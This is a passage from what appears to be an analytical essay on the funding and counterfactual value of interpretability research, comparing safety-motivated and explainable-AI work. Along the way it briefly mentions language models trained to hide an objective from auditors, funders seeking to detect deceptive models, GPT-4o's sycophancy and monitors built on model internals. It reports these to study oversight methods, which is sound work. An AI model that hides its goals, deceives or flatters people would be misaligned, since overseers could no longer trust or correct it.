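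Potts worked in interpretability and was enthusiastic about it. He wanted deep causal theories of neural networks and cited cases where interpretability had already led to better models, but he could not point to a success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis. Potts wrote that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for later. He advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety".

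Safety researchers and Potts studied the same models, valued causal evidence and attended the same meeting, but still had different goals for the work. The contact may have changed methods, since Nanda and colleagues named Potts as an influence four months later. One discussion paper can't show how many academics agreed with him.

Other researchers want to combine the goals. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a system that would let experts in a subject such as medicine question a model, receive explanations in terms of their own expertise, and order corrections without understanding how AI works. These experts would be both users and auditors. The paper is a research agenda, so it shows only that the two goals are compatible in theory. If different goals explain the divergence, the fields should merge once such systems succeed, and continued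 separation would need another explanation.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

These cases favour a combined explanation, in which different goals keep the fields working on different problems, while models and personal contact have much more influence on their methods. The evidence is thin. Four groups provide at most three independent contrasts, too few to estimate the effects of five possible causes, even if every entry in the comparison table were undisputed. The cases also overlap. Samek helped expose the horse classifier and also helped define the culture it illustrates, and Bau, Kim, Wattenberg and Nanda each appear in more than one case.

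The years since 2023 don't cleanly separate the explanations either, because several things changed at once. The two fields' models and venues became more alike, AI systems became more capable, and companies found real misbehaviour to investigate. Any of these changes could have pushed researchers towards simpler and more practical tools.

Citations between matched papers would provide a better test. Suppose that two papers from the same year and conference both train linear probes on the same language model, one to detect deception and the other to explain to moderators why the model flagged a comment. A researcher could collect many such papers and estimate how the probability that paper *i* cites an earlier paper *j* depends on what they share:

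log[*P*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *P*ᵢⱼ)] = *a* + *b*₁*G* + *b*₂*M* + *b*₃*E* + *b*₄*V* + *b*₅*T*

Here *G*, *M*, *E*, *V* and *T* each equal 1 if the papers share, respectively, a goal, a type of model, a standard of evaluation, a venue or circle of authors, and a set of terms, and 0 otherwise. If *b*₄ were 0.7, sharing a venue or circle would roughly double the odds of a citation, all else equal. After accounting for the other factors, *b*₁ should stay large if the explanation from goals is right, and *b*₅ should if the explanation from naming is right.

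Goals would be the hardest of these to record. Biecek and Samek quote the researcher Zachary Lipton's complaint that interpretability papers discuss trust, fairness or causality and then do work that has little to do with any of them. A study could infer a paper's goal more reliably from the task used to test its method than from its introduction. The study would also have to include forum posts and web articles.

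Even a large *b*₄ would not show whether separate venues caused the separation or resulted from it. To find out, researchers need a change in venues that had nothing to do with anyone's goals. The Association for Computational Linguistics provided one when it dropped the preprint policy that had deterred some mechanistic researchers. If venues matter, those researchers should have begun to cite and use more NLP work after the change, while their use of computer-vision research, which the policy did not affect, should have followed its earlier trend. A study of this change would have to track methods as well as citations, because a reviewer can make authors add a reference without changing how they work.

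## Who funded and carried out the research

Funding records are another way to study the separation between the fields, because a funder's purpose is usually easier to establish than a researcher's. Funders often state a grant's purpose when they announce it, and researchers name their funders in their papers' acknowledgements. However, the records are incomplete, and the totals depend heavily on what counts as safety research.

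### Safety papers at three conferences

In 2026, a group of analysts used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety research. Interpretability was the largest subject among these, with 657 papers. Until 2022, the largest had been adversarial robustness, the defence of models against inputs designed to make them fail. Safety research rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

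The analysts then searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a passing mention. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with available text had a confirmed tie to a name on the list. Of these, 120 credited Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The next most credited philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with ten papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with eight.

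The share of safety papers with such a tie fell from 56% (five of nine) in 2019 to 16% (150 of 954) in 2026. The 2019 sample is so small that one tie fewer would have made its share 44%. The counts are more informative. Papers with a tie increased thirtyfold, while papers without one increased about 200-fold, from four to 804. The analysts estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

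A paper with a tie to the list didn't necessarily have a safety grant, because the list includes large AI companies. Researchers from Google DeepMind appear on 107 of the safety papers, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51, but many of these papers had lead authors at other organisations. When the analysts credited each paper to the organisation that led it, the top three were the training programme MATS with 48, the Montreal research institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Mila's count is somewhat inflated, because the analysts credited non-commercial organisations more readily than companies.

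The analysts' main results give these ties only for safety research as a whole. Interpretability's share is hard to infer from those totals, because 600 papers with ties could include most of the 657 on interpretability or very few of them. The analysts have released their data for each paper, so anyone could calculate the share.

The 657 papers also do not include all interpretability papers, because the analysts counted explainable AI separately. Moshkovitz and colleagues found 617 explainability papers at the same three conferences in 2023 and 2024, whereas the safety class contains 471 papers from those years on all subjects combined. At least 146 of the explainability papers must therefore fall outside the safety class, and probably many more do.

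Workshop papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts are all missing. This omission is especially serious for planted-behaviour tests. The safety class includes only five papers on "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw to study it.

### How the definition changes the count

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, estimates in *Still a drop in the bucket* that researchers released about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. The conference classification found far fewer, with 215 safety papers for 2019 to 2023, about 0.9% of accepted papers.

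The first count is about 200 times the second, but the shares differ only by a factor of about two. Most of the gap between the counts therefore comes from the size of ETO's collection. ETO's figures imply more than two million AI articles, while the second count draws on about 23,000 conference papers. The definition of safety has more effect on which research is counted, and so on who appears to have done it.

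ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines AI safety research as work that aims to make AI systems function as intended, with few harmful side effects in real use. This ordinarily includes research on explainability, bias, robustness, testing and user training. A method that helps a bank explain a refused loan would qualify. ETO's staff labelled sample articles by this definition, and ETO built a classifier to label the rest. ETO describes the results as estimates, because the classifier makes mistakes and reasonable people would draw the boundary elsewhere.

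Under this definition, user-facing explainable AI and safety-motivated interpretability both count as AI safety, and the leading producers are Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Specialised safety organisations account for only a small share of the research. Even if they had backed all 215 conference papers from 2019 to 2023, those papers would make up less than half a percent of ETO's total. That figure probably understates their share, because nobody has searched ETO's other articles for their names.

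The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* goes to the other extreme and defines the field by motive. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on a vast scale.) One of its compilers called some papers by Dan Hendrycks borderline, and leaned towards excluding them, because they would exist even if nobody did research for the sake of TAI safety. This is a sensible way to isolate the safety community's own contribution, but the resulting count can't be used to test whether safety concerns led to additional research, because the compilers have already judged that they did for every paper they include.

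A third approach, taken in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), draws the boundaries using a map that groups papers by their citation links. Two clusters were dominated by interpretability. One, with 3,521 papers, covered a range of techniques for understanding machine-learning models, and the other, with 1,483, covered extracting decision rules from neural networks. From samples, Toner and Acharya estimated that 86% and 79% of the papers, respectively, were relevant, or about 4,200 in all.

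Toner and Acharya found it harder to decide whether to include a cluster of papers on language-processing models. Some of the papers studied how these models represent language, but much of the rest was about building and testing models, so they left the cluster out. Some NLP interpretability research was therefore separate from the main interpretability literature in the citation data, as we would expect if venues and networks explain the divergence.

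They also found that the European Union was a close second to the United States in interpretability research, and suggested that the prospect of a legal right to explanation under the GDPR may have encouraged European researchers. This is consistent with demand from regulators driving the field, but the figures cover only where the authors worked, not who funded them or why.

### Open Philanthropy's calls

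Toner and Acharya used a version of the map that predates August 2021, so those 4,200 papers already existed when Open Philanthropy invited proposals on AI alignment that autumn. Open Philanthropy offered academics, companies and independent researchers up to $1 million per project over a maximum of two years. Chris Olah wrote the call's section on interpretability, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published as *Interpretability*.

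Olah asked for research that would turn trained networks into algorithms people can understand, so that auditors could catch safety problems nobody had thought to test for. The most extreme example was a model that behaves well during training but pursues other goals afterwards. Olah preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a network to a looser account of the whole, and required methods that could discover unexpected algorithms without assuming in advance what a network computes.

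These conditions favoured circuit analysis over saliency maps and concept activation vectors. The call was open to other ideas, but it said that most projects would probably resemble the circuits work. The funder's goal became a preference for a method because the person who described the goal had also founded that line of research, so it is hard to separate the influence of goals from that of personal networks here.

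The money nevertheless went to people outside the circuits group. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists the resulting grants, awarded in April 2022 and worth $16,604,737 across all research directions. The six interpretability recipients all worked at universities and included David Bau, who had developed network dissection, and Yonatan Belinkov, an NLP interpretability researcher. An earlier version of the announcement, published by Open Philanthropy under the same title, gave a total of $14,459,002 and did not name Belinkov.

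Neither version breaks down the total by subject. If the 24 recipients on the later list had received equal amounts, interpretability would have received about $4.2 million. Open Philanthropy also gave Northeastern University $562,128 over two years for Bau's research on language models. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* records a further $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger, to cover research, course materials on mechanistic interpretability and a mentorship programme.

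By 2025 Open Philanthropy's expectations had changed. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it said it planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months on 21 research areas, seven of them under the heading "model transparency". It noted that interpretability methods had rarely outperformed methods that ignore a model's internals. The only one of the seven areas it marked as a favourite was using a model's internals for realistic tasks, such as steering the model or finding inputs that make it misbehave. For research on finding features, it sought alternatives to sparse autoencoders.

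Seven months later, on 18 November 2025, the organisation announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Anyone tracing the funding will find its grants under both the old and new names.

### Other funders, governments and companies

Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, opened a pilot programme for interpretability in 2026. It offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for methods that detect or correct deceptive behaviour in language models, with applications due by 26 May. Applicants had to aim for tools that beat methods without access to a model's weights. The programme excluded work on better sparse autoencoders unless it tested their effect on monitoring or steering.

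Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* also describes a planned contest between red teams and blue teams, in which the blue teams must find deceptive behaviour without knowing about it in advance. This makes the planted-behaviour test a funder's condition of success as well as a research method. But the programme allows for tools aimed at users too, such as a dashboard that shows how truthful a model is being alongside its text. A wider Schmidt Sciences call on trustworthy AI, due nine days earlier, offered grants of up to $5 million.

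*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a database of events and grants through June 2026, found only $1.04 million in grants for interpretability and concluded that the field had received far more attention from researchers than funding. That total is too low, since the Northeastern and Geiger grants alone come to about $1.3 million, even excluding the 2022 awards. The database assigns each grant to one subject, so its total can leave out interpretability work funded by a broader grant.

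In the database, government funding overtakes philanthropy around 2023. The largest government entries are about $159 million for the UK's AI safety institute and related projects, and $74 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA. Canada's AI safety institute follows with $36.5 million, and the database also lists $20 million from the US National Science Foundation for research on safe learning systems. None of these amounts is specific to interpretability. The only DARPA entry is $10 million for a programme on robustness, so the database leaves out DARPA's earlier programme on explainable AI.

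The claim about governments is doubtful even for AI safety in general. The database lists about $177 million in individual grants from Open Philanthropy over its whole history. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which relies partly on best guesses, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1 billion in 2026. If these figures are roughly right, the database omits most of the largest donor's recent giving.

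The amounts that can be tied to interpretability are much smaller:

| Date | Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | $16.6 million in all | Alignment research; 6 of 24 named recipients worked on interpretability |
| After April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $562,128 | Bau's work on language models |
| Undated | Open Philanthropy | $737,000 | Geiger's research group |
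| Early 2025 | Open Philanthropy | About $40 million planned | 21 areas, seven on model transparency |
| May 2026 deadline | Schmidt Sciences | $300,000 to $1 million per project | Detecting and correcting deceptive behaviour |
| By mid-2026 | Investors, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety* | $50 million | Shares in the interpretability company Goodfire |

Investors in Goodfire expect a return, so their investment is not comparable with a grant. The table also leaves out what may be the largest item, the salaries and computing that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for their own interpretability teams. Much of the best-known circuits research came from such teams. Philanthropy may have contributed indirectly, since Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in March 2017, before Olah's circuits group worked there. But that grant was for general support, so it is unclear how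 much, if any, paid for circuits research.

### Which results came first

Publication dates also show whether researchers without safety funding had already produced a type of result. The next table compares early examples from four families of work. A result counts as safety-backed if a safety organisation supported it or if it came from a company team working on interpretability for safety reasons. The last column lists the researchers' employers, which is only a rough guide to who paid, since academics often work on outside grants.

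| Family of work | Early result without safety backing | Early result with it | Lag | Employers, earlier and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept directions | 2017, concept activation vectors | 2023, reading and controlling a language model's representations | 6 years | Google; Center for AI Safety, among others |
| Learned dictionaries of features | 2018, sparse coding in NLP | 2023, sparse autoencoders on language models | 5 years | Universities; Anthropic |
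| Causal interventions on language models | 2018, changing internal states to check a probe | 2022, disabling attention heads to study induction | 4 years | Universities; Anthropic |
| Planted-behaviour audits: a wrong cue or label | 2016, a husky classifier trained to be flawed | 2019, the auditing game with image networks | 3 years | University of Washington; OpenAI |
| Planted-behaviour audits: a hidden objective | No earlier example known | 2025, the auditing game with a language model | None | Anthropic, among others |

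Most of the dates for language models come from the history by Saphra and Wiegreffe, who do not record the funders of the papers they cite. The lags depend on the choice of examples. If the first row were limited to steering vectors, the gap would shrink to one year, because Saphra and Wiegreffe trace these to a 2022 paper by Subramani and colleagues as well as to 2023 work by Turner and colleagues. If the row included arithmetic with word vectors, which became popular in 2013, the gap would be ten years. Safety researchers may also have posted early versions on forums that histories of published papers overlook.

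After 2021, it is harder to separate work that safety funders backed from work they didn't, because they began to support people who were already doing similar research. Bau and Belinkov are the clearest case. Their paper with Meng on locating facts in a language model, one of the best-known examples of causal intervention, first came out in February 2022. Both appear on the list of grants from April of that year, so those grants cannot be the reason they began the work.

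Planted-behaviour audits have the most complicated history. An early one came from explainable AI. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they planted a flaw by training a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then tested whether people who saw its explanations would notice. Olah's team at OpenAI ran an audit game six years before the 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues, which *A Genealogy of AI Safety* calls the first real one. The 2025 audit was new in that the planted flaw was an objective and the model was trained not to reveal it. No user-facing study had a reason to build such a model, and this is the only row in which safety-backed researchers came first.

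The choice of families also affects the conclusion, because all four are closely related to work outside the safety community. Circuit analysis would suggest a different conclusion, since it was new within computer vision. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the work on induction heads with advancing the study of language models. By 2019, NLP researchers had described the behaviour of many individual attention heads, and Anthropic's researchers then explained how pairs of heads work together.

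## What each explanation implies for the value of safety funding

The counterfactual value of safety funding is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened if funders had spent the money on something else. Publication dates only show who came first, so they can't establish this difference on their own. If a university group would have developed the same method a year later, the funding made the method available a year earlier, but if nobody else would ever have developed it, the method exists because of the funding.

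### Years gained and chances improved

One measure of counterfactual value is time. If a result appears at date *T*₁ with the funding and would have appeared at *T*₀ without it, then

years gained = *T*₀ − *T*₁

Suppose funded researchers publish in 2026 a way to detect a certain kind of deception, and without the funding, others would have published it in 2029. The funding made the method available three years earlier. But if no company uses it before 2028, only the last of those years makes any difference.

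The other measure is the change in the probability that the result exists by the time people need it. If they need it by date *D*, the change is

Δ*P* = P(*T*₁ ≤ *D*) − P(*T*₀ ≤ *D*)

If the method has an 80% chance of existing by 2030 with the funding and a 50% chance without it, the funding raises that chance by 30 percentage points. This measure still works when the result might never have appeared without the funding, which would leave the first formula with no date *T*₀.

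The two measures can give different impressions of the same funding. Suppose that without it there is a 10% chance each year that somebody develops the method, and that the funding doubles this to 20%. The average wait falls from ten years to five, but the gain in probability depends on the deadline:

| Deadline | Chance without funding | Chance with funding | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
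| 1 year | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| 5 years | 41% | 67% | 26 |
| 20 years | 88% | 99% | 11 |

Safety funding has little time to work if dangerous AI is one year away, and if it is twenty years away, somebody else would probably succeed anyway. Two people can therefore agree about how much a grant speeds up research and still disagree about its value because they expect dangerous AI at different times.

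Paul Christiano applied the first measure to his own work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, and some people in the safety community argued that this work had done harm by speeding up AI. Christiano's "wild guess" was that his work there between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought the technique would matter more over time, but that this also made it more certain that others would have developed it anyway.

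In the comments on the post, Christiano also estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while a critic, Oliver Habryka, estimated eight to sixteen. Since their estimates differed severalfold even for one of the world's best-known products, nobody should expect precise figures for the effect of a line of interpretability research.

### Leech's model and Shlegeris's reply

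A rougher approach is to estimate how much of the useful work came from people outside the safety community. Gavin Leech tried this in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). Effective altruism, a movement that looks for where money and effort do the most good, had favoured AI safety partly because hardly anyone seemed to be working on it. One 2017 estimate was fewer than 100 people. Leech thought such figures left out academics whose work helped with safety despite having other aims.

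Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. To find the safety-relevant share of their work, *SR*, he used four quantities:

*SR* = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

*C* is the share of academic AI work that aims to make systems more capable, and *S* is the share on short-term safety, such as making current systems reliable. *CS* is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety. *SL* is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety, meaning the control of extremely advanced AI.

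With invented values of *C* = 90%, *S* = 5%, *CS* = 10% and *SL* = 20%, the formula gives *SR* = 0.018 + 0.010, or 2.8%. Among 90,000 academics, that is equivalent to 2,520 people. Leech assumed that a unit of this work was 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed directly at advanced AI, so the 2,520 academics would count for about 504 dedicated researchers. Leech knew of only 37 people working full-time among the 94 who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018.

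Leech concluded that academics contributed at least as much as the dedicated researchers, to within an order of magnitude. He had little confidence in the exact figures, and after reading the comments he wrote that they were probably wrong but that the argument was sound.

*SL* multiplies both terms, so if short-term work doesn't help with advanced AI at all, the academic contribution is zero no matter how many academics there are. Leech considered transparency research the most obvious case of overlap. But one reader, who was introducing AI models into hospital radiology clinics, estimated that more than 90% of explainability research did very little to show how models work and was therefore irrelevant to existential safety. The reader considered the circuits work the only real exception. Leech replied that he tended to ignore explainable AI, which is hard to reconcile with using transparency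 as his clearest example.

Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions. Shlegeris thought that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would seldom solve its core problems. He estimated that dedicated safety researchers had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value. He also pointed out that Leech listed nine academic contributions from two decades but rated two pieces of dedicated work from a single year as more significant than any of them.

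The disagreement is easier to see with an example. Suppose academics put in *k* times as much relevant effort as dedicated researchers, and let *d* be the discount on each unit. The dedicated researchers' share of the value is

1 / [1 + *k*(1 − *d*)]

If *k* is 10 and the discount is 80%, the academics' work is worth 10 × 0.2 = 2 units for every unit of dedicated work, so the dedicated researchers provide one third of the value. For them to provide 70%, the academics' work must be worth only 0.43 units, which requires a discount of about 96%. Leech and Shlegeris would then be disagreeing about whether a unit of academic work is worth 1/5 or about 1/23 of a unit of dedicated work.

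No measurement available in 2020 could show which of those values was right. Another reader thought that doing relevant work without knowing about the danger might reduce its value by 10% or by 98%. In the same example, the academics' share would be 90% with the 10% reduction and 17% with the 98% reduction.

Even an exact share would not measure counterfactual value. Dedicated researchers might have done 70% of the valuable work, but academics would have done most of that work a year later. The shares also depend on the assumption that contributions simply add up, and one commenter objected that some kinds of safety research are useless without others. If catching a deceptive model requires both a method for reading activations and a realistic test of that method, removing either one loses the whole benefit.

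### If goals or models caused the gap

For interpretability, each explanation of the gap is partly a claim about *SL*, the fraction of outside work that also serves the safety purpose. If goals caused the gap, that fraction is small, and safety funding paid for work that other people had no reason to do. The best example is the audit in which four teams tried to find the objective that a language model had been trained to hide. A bank has no reason to set up such an exercise. Without safety-motivated researchers, the chance that anyone would have run one by now might be close to zero, so almost all its value would be counterfactual.

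However, other people may develop their own reasons to do this research. Potts wants interpretability research partly because the best techniques tend to be able to improve models directly, which would be a good reason to study them even if AI posed no danger. Leech expected the economic incentive to solve safety problems to grow as AI became more capable, and ordinary legal liability to discourage lesser harms. The investigations Lindsey describes at Anthropic fit this prediction, since any company whose product had attacked someone else's computer would want to know why. The explanation from goals therefore suggests that funding early audits was very valuable, but that funding similar work today is less so.

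Safety-motivated research also doesn't always depend on safety grants. Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay for their own interpretability teams, and Anthropic's staff did much of the work on the hidden-objective audit. If goals caused the gap, much of the credit belongs to people who cared about the danger and to the companies that employed them. Donors deserve credit only for the work that would not have happened without their money.

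If the difference in models caused the gap, outside researchers would have developed similar methods once they turned to language models, and safety funding mainly produced those methods sooner. Reinforcement learning from human feedback may be a precedent. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes how this line of safety research became part of mainstream machine learning. If the same happens to interpretability, the value of the funding depends on how much longer other researchers would have taken to develop the methods.

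That length of time is hard to estimate. Zhao and colleagues took up circuit methods within three years, but they had the original papers to read. Independent discoveries are better evidence. NLP researchers were using sparse coding five years before safety researchers adopted it, so safety funding can't have brought the basic idea forward, though it could have brought forward its use on large models.

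AI systems that do research may shrink these gains. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Suppose outside researchers would need four more years to reproduce a result at today's speed. If AI makes them four times as fast, they will need only one, so the early result saves one year instead of four. But faster research may also bring dangerous models sooner, which would make that one year more valuable.

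### If evaluation, networks or naming caused the gap

If evaluation explains the divergence, safety funding contributed new tests. A good test can be worth more than a good method because it changes how other people spend their own money. If 200 outside researchers each spend 5% of their time finding hidden flaws because of a public benchmark, the benchmark adds ten researcher-years of work every year. Negative results can also be valuable. AuditBench showed that clever prompting beat the tools that used a model's internals, which may keep other funders from paying for tools that don't work.

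This benefit depends on whether outsiders would have built such tests themselves. They had already built simpler ones, such as the husky classifier, but the idea of training a model to hide its flaw came from the safety goal. The value of new tests therefore partly overlaps with the value of new goals, and adding the two together would count the overlap twice.

If separate networks caused the gap, funders paid for some work that already existed, and they must subtract it when estimating the value of their funding. Suppose a funder supports ten projects, and four of them repeat work that NLP researchers have published. Two of those four are still useful because they confirm the old result on a larger model, so the funder has paid for ten projects and got eight useful ones. If two of those eight would have gone ahead on an ordinary university grant, the counterfactual gain is six projects.

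Nobody has measured how much work the two fields duplicated. If they diverged because they were isolated from each other, funding introductions between their researchers may have been better value than funding research. Open Philanthropy's grants to David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov put safety money into groups that already knew the older literature, and a few such grants might prevent many repeated projects.

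If the two fields use the same methods under different names, safety funding deserves little credit for inventing them, and its value lies in scale and application. Kim and colleagues had concept directions in 2017, but nobody had yet used one to stop a language model from recognising that it was being tested. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, counted Anthropic's experiment of this kind among the case studies that influenced him. Few people outside the safety community had a reason to apply concept directions to that problem.

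Scale is a weaker argument for donors. Training a sparse autoencoder with millions of features on a commercial model takes computing power and access to the model, and AI companies have both. A donor adds something only if the company would not have paid for the work, or if the money gives outsiders access they would otherwise lack. Nanda's team reasons similarly in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, where it says it chooses problems by comparative advantage, which leads it towards work that others are less well placed to do.

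More than one of these explanations can be true, each for a different part of the research. If researchers' goals determined which problems they studied, and models and personal contact shaped their methods, then funding a new kind of audit could have a high counterfactual value, but funding a new way to find directions in activation space might only have produced it a year or two sooner. A single estimate of the value of interpretability funding would hide that difference.

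### Safety funding changed the comparison group

The current work of researchers without safety funding doesn't show what would have happened if that funding had never existed, because safety money also drew academics into the field.

In Saphra and Wiegreffe's account, students need advisers and "funders need grant recipients". Charities connected with effective altruism had given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability research, and new students were excited about it. Many NLP interpretability researchers therefore began to use the term to signal that they were part of the same conversation.

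Some of these academics may have changed only what they call their work. A researcher who would have trained probes on language models anyway, and now calls the work mechanistic, adds nothing to the counterfactual value of the funding, while one who gave up studying grammar to work on detecting deception adds a great deal. A count of mechanistic papers would include work by both, and either could have made the change without receiving a safety grant.

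*How much of ML research is about AI safety* found in its conference count that only 16% of the safety papers from 2026 (150 of 954) had a visible tie to the safety community, and concluded that the field's growth now comes mostly from researchers outside it. But the number of papers the community is responsible for depends on how much it influenced those researchers and what would have been written without it. If a quarter of the other 804 papers exist only because the community made the subject popular, trained the students or built the tools, it is responsible for 351 papers, or 37%. If it led to none of those 804 papers, and half of the 150 would have appeared anyway, it is responsible for 75, or 8%.

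Christiano and Habryka ran into the same difficulty over RLHF. Christiano argued that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have developed it or something equally good. Habryka replied, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that Schulman had safety motives too, so his team could not show what people without such motives would have done. Anthropic was the only other company with a similar training process, and many of its people had come from the same group. Habryka wanted to see teams with no connection to Christiano. Such teams are getting harder to find in interpretability, since Bau and Belinkov are outside the circuits group but have both received safety grants.

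NLP interpretability before 2022 is a cleaner comparison, because many of its researchers did not know that the mechanistic community existed. But it probably underestimates how much interpretability work would have followed without safety funding. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, seven months after Open Philanthropy's grants, and would have attracted many more people to study language models anyway.

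Funders could learn more from their own records. Open Philanthropy, for example, could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant in 2022 with those who narrowly missed one, and see how many of the rejected projects went ahead. This would measure the grants' effect on applicants but miss the wider effect of safety funding, since a rejected applicant might have stayed with the subject because that funding had made it fashionable.

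Safety grants can also pay for work that other funders would have supported. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* (2023) predicted that academics would do a growing share of safety research, and suggested that safety funders might fund work that academics would not do. One reader went further, arguing that effective altruist funders should generally not pay for anything likely to win an ordinary academic grant. Another expected academics to be more interested in mechanistic interpretability than in most alignment research. If both readers are right, interpretability is one of the first subjects that safety funders should leave to other funders.

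That advice is sound only if the ordinary grant would pay for the same project. A science agency might support a study of how language models represent grammar but reject a proposal to train a model to deceive its developers. If safety money pays for a project the agency would have supported, the money is not entirely wasted, because the agency can give its grant to someone else. But the safety funder has in effect paid for the agency's next choice, which may have nothing to do with safety.

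Saphra and Wiegreffe think that if the alignment community lost interest, many mechanistic researchers might leave and some generous resources might disappear, while other researchers would carry on out of curiosity and a belief that people should understand the tools they use. The work that continued would be the best available estimate of what others would do without safety funding, but the estimate would be too high because safety money had trained some of the people who stayed.

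### Whether the research proves useful

Being early is worth nothing if the result is useless. A fuller estimate multiplies the gain in probability by the chance *u* that the method works well enough to prevent harm:

value = Δ*P* × *u* × (harm the method would prevent)

Sceptics within the safety community have mainly attacked *u*. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie (2023) called the overall case for impact "quite poor". Segerie also criticised explainable AI, having never seen anyone in industry use Grad-CAM, a well-known saliency method.

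A more detailed argument comes from *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue between Nanda and several sceptics, including the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Researchers can test an explanation of part of a network by replacing that part with a simple program that does what the explanation describes. They then measure how much performance remains, compared with replacing the part's output with its average. The sceptics pointed out that on this scale GPT-2 small, a weak early model, is most of the way to GPT-4. An explanation that accounts for 90% of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover only what harmless models can also do. By their rough calculation, anything below 98% would leave a model no better than GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor.

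The best example Nanda could offer fell far short of that standard. His students had explained 77% of the effect of one attention head in GPT-2 small, or 30–40% under a stricter version of the test. Nanda found the sceptics' point compelling but doubted that researchers needed to explain 99% of a model. He thought that GPT-4's advantage lay mostly in a few crucial places, so a partial explanation could be enough if it covered them.

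Nanda and Greenblatt agreed that the research was not yet useful for practical tasks. Greenblatt still thought it deserved some funding, and compared this to industrial policy, in which a government subsidises a promising industry before it can compete. By that comparison, the funding makes sense only if the research eventually becomes competitive with alternatives. Greenblatt wanted projects that measured usefulness directly or compared the methods with alternatives.

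The argument that safety funding has little value rests on these doubts and on the history of the methods. Researchers outside AI safety had developed several of the main methods years before safety researchers adopted them, and AI companies have their own reasons to understand their products and more money than any donor. On this view, safety funding sped up research that others would have done anyway, and the resulting methods have yet to outperform simpler alternatives.

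The strongest argument that safety funding has high value rests on the problem it addressed rather than the methods it produced. Without people who worried about hidden objectives, the techniques for finding such objectives might not have existed when companies needed them, which may be now. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. If models' written reasoning becomes too unreliable to be worth checking, even an imperfect view of their internals could be very valuable. A head start of a few years would matter most if dangerous models arrive soon.

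Invented numbers can illustrate how far apart these cases are. Suppose that in the high case, funding raises the chance that a method exists in time from 20% to 60%, and the method has a 50% chance of working. The funding then adds 20 percentage points to the chance of having a method that works. In the low case, funding raises the chance that a method exists in time from 80% to 85%, and the method has a 10% chance of working, so the funding adds half a percentage point. The difference is fortyfold, although none of the assumed numbers is absurd.

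Evidence since 2023 has made some of these numbers less uncertain. Results from AuditBench and Google DeepMind count against a high *u* for sparse autoencoders, while Anthropic's monitors and investigations count in favour of simpler or newer ways to use a model's internals. But company teams did the most useful of that work, so it is stronger evidence that safety-motivated research can be valuable than that philanthropic grants produced the value.
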